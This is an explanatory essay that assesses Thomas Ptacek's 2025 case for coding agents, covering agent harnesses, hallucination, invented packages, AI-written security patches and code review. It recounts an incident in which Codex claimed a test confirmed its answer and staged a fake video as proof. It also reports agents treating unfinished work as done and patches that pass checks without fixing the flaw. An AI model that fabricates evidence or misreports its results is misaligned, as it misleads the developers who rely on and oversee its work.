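# Thomas Ptacek's "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts" and the Case for Coding Agents

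## What did Ptacek argue, and what is a coding agent?

*My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* is an essay on AI-assisted programming by Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher and software developer. He published it on 2 June 2025 on the blog of Fly.io, the cloud company where he worked. The essay is about large language models (LLMs), programs that have learned from large amounts of text to continue any text they are given, including computer code. Ptacek wrote it for programmers who saw no serious use for LLMs in their work. He calls them friends, says they are smarter than he is, and attributes to them "a bone-deep belief that AI is a fad". A skeptic here is someone who doubts that LLMs are useful for professional programming, whatever they think of AI in general.

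Ptacek has worked in software security since 1995. His short biography, *Thomas H. Ptacek*, lists two security firms he co-founded, Matasano Security and Latacora. To keep readers from dismissing him as a non-programmer, he says in the essay that he has shipped software since the mid-1990s, in languages including C, Ruby, Python, Go and Rust. He limits his argument to software development and is inclined to believe the skeptics about art, music and writing. He also doesn't fault people who resent being told to use AI at work, and he calls executives' mandates to adopt LLMs bad strategy.

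The essay drew 695 comments on the discussion site Hacker News within two hours, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*. Willison quoted a comment in which Ptacek said that many readers had mistaken his goal. Ptacek wanted to disrupt a "static, unproductive equilibrium of uninformed arguments" about how the technology works, not necessarily to persuade readers. That aim is more modest than the title suggests, and an essay can achieve it even if some of its details are wrong.

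Five claims carry the argument, in this order:

1. The skeptics are judging old tools. Anyone who tried and failed to use an LLM for code six months earlier (or, a footnote adds, two years earlier with GitHub's assistant Copilot) was not doing what serious users did by June 2025.
2. Those users work with agents, which run programs and react to the results. An assistant that only suggests text is a different tool.
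3. Developers remain responsible for whatever they merge, meaning whatever they accept into the main version of a project's code. If other people will depend on the code, the developer has to read it.
4. Hallucination hardly matters in programming. The word means invented content presented as fact, and in code that is typically a function, parameter or package that does not exist. An agent sees the resulting error and tries again, so Ptacek considers the problem more or less solved.
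5. Mediocre code is often fine. Not all code is equally important, and a tool that supplies the dull part saves people from writing it.

Ptacek also discusses, more briefly, programming as a craft, lost jobs, the licensing of the code that LLMs learned from, and artificial general intelligence, which he says he does not care about.

Ptacek's employer, Fly.io, had a financial interest in coding agents because it rents out virtual machines, and agents need machines to run the code they write. Eight weeks before his essay, *Our Best Customers Are Now Robots* (2025), a post on the company's blog, reported that the users driving most of its growth "aren't people at all". The founder, Kurt Mackey, who later mentioned in *Turn And Face The Strange* (2026) that he wrote the post, linked the growth to vibe coding, which is building software by prompting a model without reading the code it writes.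 He admitted in the post that he could not discuss the subject without "talking our book", a trader's phrase for promoting what one already owns. In the same month as Ptacek's essay, Fly.io launched its own coding agent, which its developer Chris McCord introduced in *Phoenix.new*.

The stake has grown since. Intel Capital's July 2026 press release, *Fly.io Doubles Down on Computers for Agents with $25M*, put companies built around agents at about two-thirds of revenue among Fly.io's largest customers. Ptacek's essay does not mention the stake, which is a good reason to discount his testimonials, such as the unnamed friend who feels he is "sipping rocket fuel". The stake matters much less for his account of how an agent works, because any programmer can check that by building one.

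### Autocomplete, the chat page and the agent

People who say they have "tried AI for coding" may mean any of three quite different things.

An autocomplete assistant suggests the next lines of code while the developer types. NYU Tandon's *Award-winning Tandon researchers are exposing the flaws underwriting AI-generated code* compares early Copilot to the phone feature that completes sentences. The assistant doesn't run code or see results, so the developer has to find out whether the suggestion works. GitHub advised Copilot users that the code "should still be run and tested locally". The assistant also can't explore the project. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that the editor selects beforehand which parts of the code the model will receive.

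A developer using a chat page describes a problem, copies the answer into an editor, runs it, and pastes the error message back into the chat. The model gets only the feedback that the developer thinks to paste. Ptacek has little patience with skeptics who have only used models this way.

A coding agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools that let it read and edit files, run programs and react to the results. Ptacek says agents search the codebase on their own, write files directly, compile code, run tests, use the version-control system Git, and run linters, which are programs that flag suspicious or badly styled code without executing it. The developer delegates a whole task and gets back a finished change, often as a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before merging.

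A product's name doesn't always show whether it is autocomplete or an agent. *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)* (Nikolic, 2025) announced in February 2025 a version of Copilot that reads compile errors and test output and corrects its own work until the task is complete. After that, "I tried Copilot" could refer to autocomplete or an agent, so two programmers who disagreed about Copilot might have used different tools.

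### The loop, step by step

The part of an agent that is not the LLM is called the harness. It is ordinary code, with no AI in it, that runs the loop and the tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Robbes and colleagues give a nearly identical general version.

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. Each tool on the list has a name, a description in plain English and the parameters it takes. Codex's main tool is a shell, which means the model can ask for more or less any command a developer could type.
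2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run the command that prints the file README.md".
3. The harness detects the tool call, asks the user for permission if the tool is a sensitive one, and carries out the request. The model itself executes nothing. It has only produced text in a format that the harness can read.
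4. The harness appends the request and its output to the prompt and sends the whole of it, now longer, back to the model.
5. When a reply contains no tool call, the loop stops and the user gets the final message.

Step 4 is necessary because LLMs are stateless. As Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, they retain nothing between calls, so each call must include everything the model is to take into account. The context window limits how much text the model can take into account at one time. According to Bolin, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls on a single request and exhaust the window, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length.

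Harnesses differ widely in how they use this space. *kw-bench* (2026) compared four of them on real-world tasks and found that all four used the same loop, a model with a shell and a filesystem. But the leanest returned 277,000 characters of tool output to the model over the run, while Claude Code returned 6.78 million. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent, and in this test it was running a model it was not designed for. Each call resends all the output returned so far, so Claude Code's input totaled 164 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) over 358 calls.

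### From ping to a compiler

Ptacek explains all this most clearly in *You Should Write An Agent* (2025), published five months after the essay, where he builds an agent from scratch. He begins with a chat program of about 15 lines of Python that keeps a list called the context. When the user types a line, the program adds it to the list, sends the entire list to the model, then adds the reply to the list and prints it. This program is already a small ChatGPT, with the list as its only memory.

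To illustrate this, Ptacek keeps two lists and has the program choose between them at random for each reply. One list begins with an instruction to tell only the truth, and the other with an instruction to tell only lies. The program answers that two plus two is 4, but when he asks whether it is sure, it replies that the answer is absolutely 5. The same model produces both answers, using a different list each time.

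He then adds one tool, ping, a standard utility that sends small packets to another computer and reports whether, and how fast, it replies. He writes a description of the tool for the model, with the host to test as its one parameter; a short function that runs ping and returns the printed output; and a few lines that execute any tool call, append the output to the list and call the model again until it makes no more tool calls.

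Ptacek asked this program to describe the connectivity to Google. It reported no packet loss and latencies of about 10 milliseconds to Google's public DNS server, 31 to www.google.com and 36 to google.com. A log line he had added to the code showed that, to produce this report, the model had requested three pings, each to a different host.

The program's loop only handles tool calls. The model generated the plan to check Google and to try more than one address, neither of which is specified in the code. The tool supplied real latencies from the network. Without it, the model could at best have made up plausible numbers.

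Ptacek remarks that a program like this is surprisingly close to a working coding agent. Replacing ping with two other tools would make it one. The first is a compiler, which translates source code into runnable form and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. The second runs the project's test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the code behaves as specified.

Suppose an invoicing program written in Go fails on any price with a comma in it, such as 1,200, and a developer asks the agent for a fix. The model requests the file, and the harness returns its text. The model then requests an edit that strips out commas with strings.RemoveAll, followed by a compile. Go has no such function, so the compiler prints "undefined: strings.RemoveAll", and the harness appends that line to the context, just as it appended the ping results. With the error now in its context, the model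 requests a second edit using strings.ReplaceAll, which does exist. The code compiles, so the model requests the test suite, which includes a case for 1,200, and every test passes. The model ends the loop with a closing message, and the developer doesn't need to know that the first attempt failed.

The feedback in this cycle is real because whether the code compiles does not depend on the model's own assessment of it. Ptacek compares the harness to a Makefile, a file of build commands that either succeed or fail. He is also right that a harness can be simple. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines and a single tool, and it scored over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub. The far larger OpenHands scored 77.6%, and Claude Code 72.7%.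 The three runs used different models, so the scores cannot rank the harnesses, but they do show that a harness of about 100 lines is enough to fix real software issues.

Most of the remaining code in the big systems deals with safety, user interface and extensions. Willison agrees that the mechanics are simple but warns that building a good loop is "a great deal more work" than building a basic one. The simplicity of a harness does not establish Ptacek's further claim that an agent's strength comes more from the build and test tools around it than from the model.

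It also doesn't make the resulting code good. Suppose the invoicing program gets a customer in Germany, where 12,50 means twelve and a half. Before the repair, the program rejected that price. Now it strips the comma and bills 1,250. The code still compiles and the tests still pass, because nobody wrote a test for German prices and the loop can only return the results of checks that exist. In Willison's description of the agents of mid-2025, a skilled person sets a clear task, then "almost always" finds that the result falls short and prompts again.

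A further difficulty arises when the agent writes the check as well as the code. Ptacek's November piece lists as an open problem how to tie agents to ground truth so that they cannot stop early because they wrongly believe they have finished. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a user interface bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change, reported that a test had confirmed it, and produced a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had staged the video in an artificial browser environment built to show the failure. Luu went on to use agents more heavily.

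## Does a compiler make hallucination harmless?

Ptacek's claim about hallucination in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* rests on a narrow case, the invented function signature, in which the model calls a function that does not exist or gives a real one parameters it does not take. The agent corrects such a call by itself once the compiler rejects it, so a developer would notice only by watching the log, which Ptacek advises against. He therefore calls hallucination "(more or less) a solved problem" and tells anyone who still worries about it that their programming language has let them down. He is sure that hallucination still matters in some environments, but he doesn't name one.

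Ptacek was right in June 2025 about the error he describes, and he still is. It remains unclear how many of the mistakes in generated code are of that kind.

### One program, four mistakes

A developer working on the invoicing program might ask the agent to add a page where customers can open their old invoices and download them as PDFs. The agent could go wrong in at least four ways.

A model could call a function that doesn't exist. In Go, the program won't compile until the model corrects the call, as with strings.RemoveAll.

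The agent could mix up types, the kinds of value a program handles. For example, the invoice number in the web address is text, the one in the database is a whole number, and the agent compares them directly. Go's compiler rejects the comparison. Python doesn't check for this before the program runs, and at run time it treats the text "1042" and the number 1042 as unequal without raising an error, so the customer sees a message that the invoice does not exist. Other mix-ups, such as adding text to a number, stop a Python program, but only when the faulty line runs. An agent working in Python therefore needs a test that opens an invoice to catch the mistake.

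A coding agent could get an access rule wrong. For example, an invoice page might check that visitors have logged in but not that the invoice belongs to them, so any customer could read everyone else's invoices by changing the number in the address. This code would compile in any language, and it would pass a test in which a customer opens her own invoice. It would fail only a test in which one customer tries to open another's invoice, and the agent gets that feedback only if somebody wrote the test.

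Finally, the model could invent a package. Programmers get much of their code from packages, which they download by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). If the model makes up a name for a PDF package and nobody has published a package under that name, the installation fails and the loop handles the error. If a stranger has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the stranger's code can run on the developer's machine.

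Ptacek's argument applies to mistakes that a check outside the model reliably reports as errors. These include calls to nonexistent functions, where the compiler checks for them, and type errors in a language like Go. With a good test suite, the argument also applies to some incorrect behavior. It does not apply to a faulty access rule that nobody tested or an invented package name that a stranger has registered.

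A defender of Ptacek could fairly call a wrong access rule an ordinary bug, because the model invented nothing. But under that definition, the problem that a compiler solves is rather small. *Why LLMs Fail*, a 2026 study, gives an idea of the proportions in one difficult area. It examined 319 patches that LLMs had written to fix 64 security flaws in Java, a language with a strict compiler. Of these patches, 13.2% failed to compile and 51.4% used a fundamentally wrong repair strategy.

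### Go and Rust

Ptacek thinks the choice of language matters a good deal. He works mostly in Go, which he says LLMs write well because it has "just enough type safety", a large standard library and a repetitive idiom. He suspects that many people who say LLMs can't code really mean that LLMs can't write Rust, and he concedes that point ("Fair enough!"). In a footnote, he predicts that the Rust community will improve its tools.

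The complaints about Rust that Ptacek accepted in 2025 are hard to reconcile with the hallucination argument. Rust's compiler is stricter than Go's. For example, it rejects ordinary code in which two threads could change the same data at the same time, which Go's compiler accepts. If compiler errors were all an agent needed, agents should do better with Rust than with Go. According to the complaints, they did worse, presumably because a strict compiler helps only if the model can eventually write code it accepts.

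There is little evidence on whether Ptacek's remark about Rust still holds. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) extends research on invented packages, which had focused on Python and JavaScript, to Rust, where packages are called crates. But Rust shares this weakness with other languages, and the paper doesn't settle whether agents now write Rust as well as Go. Ptacek's remark is best read as a description of the models of early 2025. Go doesn't protect its users from invented packages either. Go programs identify packages by web address, and *Secure or Suspect* (2025), a test of small models, found that more than half of the GitHub addresses the models generated were invented.

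### Invented packages

Slopsquatting is the practice of registering a malicious package under a name that LLMs tend to invent. Nesbitt (2025) recalls in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* that the word came out of a conversation in April 2025. A researcher at Lasso Security had documented the attack in 2023, before Ptacek wrote his essay, but the essay does not mention this exception.

Spracklen and colleagues (2025) made the standard measurement in *We Have a Package for You!*, using 16 models from the 2024 era to generate 576,000 code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist. For open models, which anyone can download and run, the figure was 21.7%.

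In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked doubtful package names against the live registries that November. The share of invented packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, scored 4.8%, so at this level the gap between open and commercial models has closed. The commercial models have hardly improved. The best of them already scored 3.6% in 2024, under an older method that counted false alarms Churilov's figures exclude. By that method, the five newer models scored between 4.6% and 6.1%.

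The five models invented 2,282 distinct package names, and about six months later 25 of them had been registered. At least one of the 25 carried malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes reserve such names to keep attackers out. For about 99 names in 100, the installation would still have failed and an agent would have received the error message, much as Ptacek says. But a malicious package is worse than an ordinary bug because it can do damage during installation, before any test has run. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several companies' models.

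These figures describe single answers from models without tools. Churilov leaves agents out of the study and notes that being able to look packages up could eliminate the problem for them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that giving them retrieved information cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Some of these models were very small, and a current agent should do better. But a registry lookup shows only that a package exists, and an attacker can register one for free. A team is much safer if it restricts its agents to a list of approved packages, but the compiler doesn't provide that protection.

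### Patches that pass the checks

Security repairs are a good test of what feedback beyond the compiler can do. The agent often has an example attack or an input that crashes the program, and can rerun it to see whether the patch stops the attack or crash.

The best-known study of this comes from 1Password, which sells password managers and other security products. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (August 2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities in software including Chrome and the Linux kernel. All six had become public that spring, too recently for the models to have learned the official fixes, and all needed changes in several places. The models worked in three modes: a single attempt, repeated attempts with help from a validator, and free exploration. The researchers also varied the prompts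 and deliberately put wrong information in some of them.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that only 26.0% of 6,080 patches fixed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, such as by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, introduced a new one, or both. These totals pool the three modes, so they can't show how much the validator helped. They also include the misleading prompts, but correct guidance raised the share of clean fixes only to 31%, while wrong guidance lowered it to 15%. Underhill's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (2026) reports that the models often followed bad instructions even when the results of running the code contradicted them.

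How the patches failed is more informative than the totals. One flaw, in Spring AI, a Java toolkit for building AI applications, let a user's text reach a component that evaluates expressions and can be made to run commands. The right repair is to replace that component with a restricted one. Both models often neutralized certain characters in the user's text instead. That can stop the example attack and pass a check based on it, but the dangerous component remains, and differently written input may reach it. More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw had a weakness of this sort.

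Critics have attacked the study, with some justification. The two models graded the patches themselves, and flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a very hostile post, cites the paper's finding that these grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (2026) recounts an objection from the security firm Trail of Bits that some prompts demanded the wrong fix or prohibited testing. The ban on testing matters most here, because Ptacek recommends agents that can run tests. Trail of Bits found that 86% of the patches it counted blocked the supplied attack. The firm has its own interest, since it works with OpenAI on a patching program announced in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). It also acknowledges that blocking one attack is not a full repair. Its 86% is therefore higher than 1Password's 26% partly because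 a patch can pass the available check without fixing the flaw.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), from Georgia Tech, is a cleaner test of feedback. It tested each of ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes in open-source projects. After each attempt, a program compiled the patch, ran the project's tests and replayed the input that had caused the crash. If anything failed, the agent received the error output and could try again, up to a total of three attempts. This is very close to the loop in Ptacek's essay. The researchers then reviewed all 630 patches by hand.

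The best combination correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 crashes, or 71%. But about 20% of its patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, as were about 40% of the weakest combination's. Some agents correctly added a missing check but also made the function return early, so it skipped work it was supposed to do. Others enlarged an overflowing memory buffer without fixing the miscalculation that overfilled it.

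An earlier run on the same crashes, closer to the time of Ptacek's essay, used Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. It repaired 52% of the crashes, and about 38% of its passing patches were wrong. By February 2026 the best agents had roughly halved the share of passing patches that were wrong. Team Atlanta reduced the problem further by having a model compare several agents' patches for the same crash and choose one. Choosing from three patches worked about as well as choosing from ten.

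Wheeler also describes PatchBench, a benchmark of vulnerabilities in C and C++ whose designers tried to rule out memorized fixes and patches that stop only the example attack. The best agent solved 59% of the 213 tasks, and every agent failed the same 67. In *cve bench*, Gatti describes a typical failure in which the agent edited the right file, passed all the regression tests and said it had fixed the bug, but left the same flaw in another branch of the code.

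These rates don't apply to everyday programming, most of which is easier than repairing a kernel. But METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that in ordinary work too, maintainers would reject many changes that pass their tests.

### Ptacek's later view

Ptacek has since distinguished between what an agent can check and what it can't. In *You Should Write An Agent*, he listed as an open problem agents that treat unfinished work as finished. This is compatible with his earlier claim that hallucination is more or less solved, because an agent can use a compiler to check whether its code compiles but has no comparable tool for checking whether it has done what the developer wanted.

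In March 2026, Ptacek applied the same idea to his own specialty in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, predicting that coding agents would transform the search for security flaws within months. One reason he gave is that attempts to exploit a flaw are "straightforwardly testable success/failure trials" (quoted in Willison's 2026 post of the same name). He had already listed "closed loops" among the field's attractions in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted that February. But the test still has to be run, and Trail of Bits reports that maintainers must separate real vulnerabilities from many plausible false positives.

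The hallucination argument is strongest here. One successful trial can prove an agent's claim that it found a way into a program, but no single trial can prove that a repair will withstand every attack, including those nobody has tried. Anthropic, whose model was one of the two in 1Password's study, told the company that producing patches has outpaced verifying them. It recommended checking patches by running them instead of just inspecting them, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers for now.

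## Is mediocre code good enough if a developer reads it?

Ptacek relies on a person to catch the mistakes that compilers and tests miss. In *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, he tells developers to read any LLM-written code that other people will depend on. This makes his claim that mediocre code is often fine much easier to defend, because the developer reading the code can decide where mediocre is good enough.

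Ptacek writes that anyone who puts maximum effort into a random unit test (a test of one small piece of a program) is doing something wrong, and that their team lead should correct them. He would happily build a workbench in his basement wood shop, but when he needs an office table, he buys one. He thinks most code on most projects is tedious, so he would consider LLMs a huge gain even if they only ever wrote mediocre code.

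Developers worry that LLMs lower the ceiling for quality. Ptacek answers "Maybe", but says they also raise the floor. He says his own code looks nice but is less thorough than what he gets from Google's Gemini 2.5, the model he was using most at the time. The model's code is repetitive, but his own is convoluted in places where he tried too hard to avoid repetition.

The argument's weak point is that dull code can be important. Ptacek knows this, and his essay includes a diagram that separates tedium from importance. But a developer can't always tell in advance which dull code is important. The comma repair in the invoicing program looked dull, but it would have overcharged German customers a hundredfold.

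Although Ptacek praises mediocre code, he reads generated code line by line and merges almost nothing Gemini writes for him without editing it. He expects a developer to spend five to ten minutes adjusting a change to fit their own style. When people object that LLMs are probabilistic, he replies that a competent programmer can read and understand the code, even if the model that produced it is random.

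Some developers of large projects would have wanted better than mediocre code in mid-2025. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang (2025) recalls that early that year LLMs worked well for new projects, but their code was "too hopelessly sloppy" for a production codebase. By December, ezyang was submitting and reviewing heavily LLM-assisted changes to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

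### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often agents' code satisfies the people who would have to maintain it. Four active maintainers from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote the pull requests, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

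The benchmark grades changes by running automated tests. For the main analysis, the maintainers saw only changes that had passed, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also measured how often these four would reject good work. It gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR then divided every score by that baseline. For example, if the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, the model scores 50%, because 34% is half of 68%.

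After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 percentage points lower than the automated grader's. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

The maintainers rejected some changes mainly because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke another part of the program or did not fix the issue. These reasons shifted as the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

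Ptacek's five to ten minutes of editing could resolve many of the complaints about style. That would not be enough to repair a change that fails to fix the issue, and the developer would first have to notice the failure even though the tests had passed. METR's results therefore support his rule about reading the code more than his relaxed attitude to mediocre code.

METR's findings don't show that agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and could not revise it after feedback, whereas Ptacek's workflow, like most human work, includes revision. METR expects that better prompting would resolve many of the quality complaints. The study also includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is better evidence about 2025 than about the agents of December 2026. However, METR made the review more lenient by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

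Maintainers accept far more AI-written code when a developer has chosen what to submit and can respond to comments. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) cites an earlier count in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code.

### What happens to the code afterwards

A change that is good enough to merge can still make the next change harder to write. Agarwal and colleagues tracked open-source projects monthly before and after their first agent-written pull request, and compared them with similar projects. They measured quality with SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it.

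After adoption, SonarQube's warnings rose by about 18%. Cognitive complexity, a score for how difficult code is to follow, rose by about 39%. The researchers controlled for the amount of code in each project, so having more code does not alone explain the increases. Duplication barely changed, which suggests that copied code was not the main problem.

How much a project's output grew depended on whether it had used AI tools before. In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 36% and added lines by 77%. In another 117 projects that had already used AI-assisted editors such as Cursor, commits rose by only 3% and added lines fell by 6%, yet the complexity of their code rose by 43%. The researchers reused the methods of an earlier study of Cursor, which also found a short-term gain in speed along with code that was harder to maintain.

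These comparisons can't establish that agents caused the whole increase. In the projects that already used AI editors, complexity was significantly elevated two months before the first agent-written pull request, and the rise in warnings could be chance. The researchers also couldn't observe how carefully anyone read the changes. Still, the results suggest a problem that Ptacek's essay doesn't discuss. A reviewer can reasonably approve each of a hundred changes and end up with a program that is much harder to understand. Agarwal and colleagues recommend regularly refactoring code (reorganizing it without changing what it does) and checking specifically for complexity during reviews.

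### Reading thirteen pull requests

Near the end of his essay, Ptacek describes developers who think up 13 tasks in the morning, hand them to agents, go out, and return to 13 pull requests. They throw out three and prompt again, send five back with the feedback they would give a junior developer, and merge five. That 38% acceptance rate is quite realistic. METR's maintainers merged between a third and a half of the changes that passed the tests, before METR adjusted for the human baseline.

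Ptacek doesn't say how long reviewing takes. Suppose a prompt takes 5 minutes to write, a pull request takes 15 minutes to read, and feedback takes 10 minutes to write. Suppose also that every second attempt succeeds and that each change needs 10 minutes of editing. The editing time is the top of Ptacek's range, and the other figures are invented for illustration.

| Task | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
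|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Write the first prompts | 13 | 5 | 65 |
| Read the first attempts | 13 | 15 | 195 |
| Write feedback | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Write new prompts | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Read the second attempts | 8 | 15 | 120 |
| Edit before merging | 13 | 10 | 130 |
| **Total** | | | **575** |

The total is a little over nine and a half hours, or about 44 minutes per change. The developer saves almost three and a half hours if each change would have taken an hour to write by hand, but loses about three hours if each would have taken half an hour.

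Reading time matters most because the developer reads 21 times. If a task takes an hour by hand, the agent saves no time once a pull request takes about 25 minutes to read. An agent can therefore save a developer a lot of time on work that is slow to write and quick to check, but the developer can lose time by using one for a subtle change of a few lines.

### Glyph and Ronacher on code review

The calculation assumes the developer reads the last pull request as carefully as the first. Duerschmid, in *Modern Code Review*, puts the limit for a review session at 60 to 90 minutes and says reviewers become much less effective once a change exceeds 200 to 400 lines. The 21 readings take five and a quarter hours, or at least four sessions.

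*What Is Code Review For?* (Glyph, 2026) concludes from limits like these that teams should not use review to catch bugs at all. Glyph, an open-source developer and staunch critic of LLMs, argues that people miss bugs they aren't looking for, and even ones they are looking for if the same kind keeps recurring. He adds that they tire of staying alert, and that too many false alarms make them careless about real ones. He would leave logical errors to automated tests and common mistakes to linters.

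Glyph sees code review among people mainly as a way to pass on a team's habits and question them. A reviewer knows roughly what to expect from a colleague and can stop checking for mistakes the colleague has learned to avoid. Glyph says reviewers can't do either with LLMs, because their errors are spread more evenly and they don't learn from feedback beyond a small context window. If the model generates the code again, someone has to review all of it again.

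He had already put the economics into a formula in another post, *The Futzing Fraction*:

FF = (W + I + C + E) / (P × H)

W is the time a person needs to write a prompt, I is the time the model takes to run, C is the time a person needs to check the result, and E is the price of the run converted into working time. P is the probability that an attempt is correct, and H is the time a person would need to do the job without the model. If the result is above 1, the tool takes more time than it saves.

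With the numbers from the 13 pull requests, W is 5 minutes, C is 15 minutes and P is 5/13. I is practically zero because the developer does something else while the agent works, and E can be ignored. For a job that takes an hour by hand, the fraction is 0.87. Ten minutes of editing per finished change raises it to 1.03, a small loss, although the table showed a clear gain for the same job. The results differ because every retry in the formula has the same chance of success as the first attempt, as if feedback didn't help, whereas the second attempt in the table always succeeds. For jobs of about an hour, then, whether agents save time depends on how well they use feedback.

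Glyph also warns that people will estimate the inputs badly. They remember a ten-minute prompt that saved four hours better than the many failed prompts before it, even if the failures took six hours in total, so they tend to underestimate C and overestimate P.

Armin Ronacher, another open-source developer, had replied earlier to a different essay, Glyph's *I Think I'm Done Thinking About genAI For Now*. Glyph wrote there that he loves reviewing code because people learn from it, and that working with an agent keeps the worst parts of review and discards the benefits. He admitted that he had "woefully little experience" with the tools. Ronacher's reply, *GenAI Criticism and Moral Quandaries* (2025), appeared on 10 June, eight days after Ptacek's essay. Ronacher regards review as a fact of life and does it to get code merged, not to help its author grow. He was reviewing much more than he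 was programming and found it quite enjoyable, partly because he could ask a machine for small corrections without wondering whether he was burdening a colleague.

Ronacher shows that a programmer can like this work, which is a good answer to Glyph's complaint that it is demoralizing. It doesn't answer the later argument about attention, since someone who enjoys reviewing can still miss a bug in the fifth hour. But Glyph goes too far when he says that review is not for catching bugs, because METR's maintainers found changes that passed the tests but didn't work. They were reading small changes, however. The original human fixes in METR's sample averaged about 17 lines, far below the 400 at which Glyph says reviewers lose concentration.

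### Do developers still need to read every line?

Most of the professional developers observed in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) read what their agents wrote. The researchers observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change, and all nine were working within their own expertise. Another of the 13 wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations.

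The other three were working on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily review the code. They watched the agent's decisions and tested the running program, and two of them rejected packages the agent tried to install. One of the three was building a login system, where a mistake in an access rule is easy to miss in a quick test. Reading the code is least practical for people who don't know the field, who are also the most likely to miss such a mistake when they check in other ways.

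Two developers had drawn up plans of more than 70 steps but never ran more than six at a time. In the survey, respondents said they modified the agent's code about half the time on average, and none described agents as suitable for completely autonomous work. The researchers recruited them through AI-related projects on GitHub, so the respondents were probably more enthusiastic about agents than most programmers.

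Luu makes a serious case for giving up routine code review in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, which describes ten years at Centaur, a small processor design company. Centaur did not review code by default. It had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that ran tests around the clock. Most of the machines generated new tests with randomly varied inputs, a method called fuzzing, and almost nobody wrote tests by hand. The company shipped less than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu recalls that a group once read all the code as an experiment and found only a handful of bugs.

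On this evidence, Luu is comfortable shipping agent-written code that no human has reviewed. Many companies call that too risky, but Luu points out that even with review, they ship bugs perhaps a thousand times as often as Centaur did. Luu has since tried the same methods on many kinds of software and says they worked every time.

Centaur's record shows that a team can build very reliable products without reading every change, but it doesn't show that agents can take over the whole process. By Luu's estimate, Centaur spent about 55% of its effort on testing, and specialists with long experience did much of it. A team that drops review and keeps only ordinary tests would therefore not be following Centaur's method. Luu considers LLMs bad at testing because they write poor tests by default, and as of June 2026 their fuzzers missed basic cases unless a person gave detailed directions. Luu's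 automated loops also became less productive when they ran unattended for a few days. At work, Luu has built a pipeline that turns customers' support tickets into pull requests, and a human still reviews each fix.

Anthropic's Claude Code team takes a position between Ptacek's and Luu's. In a passage that Willison quotes, three of its members call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy. They prefer to ask what could go wrong with a change and whether a person or an automated check is better able to catch it. Claude reviews and fixes most of their changes at least once before they ask a person to look. Anthropic sells the tool, but their question is sensible, and it fits Ptacek's view that some code matters more than other code. In *Agentic Code Review*, addyo similarly argues that a side project with a dozen users and a ten-year-old business system need very different treatment.

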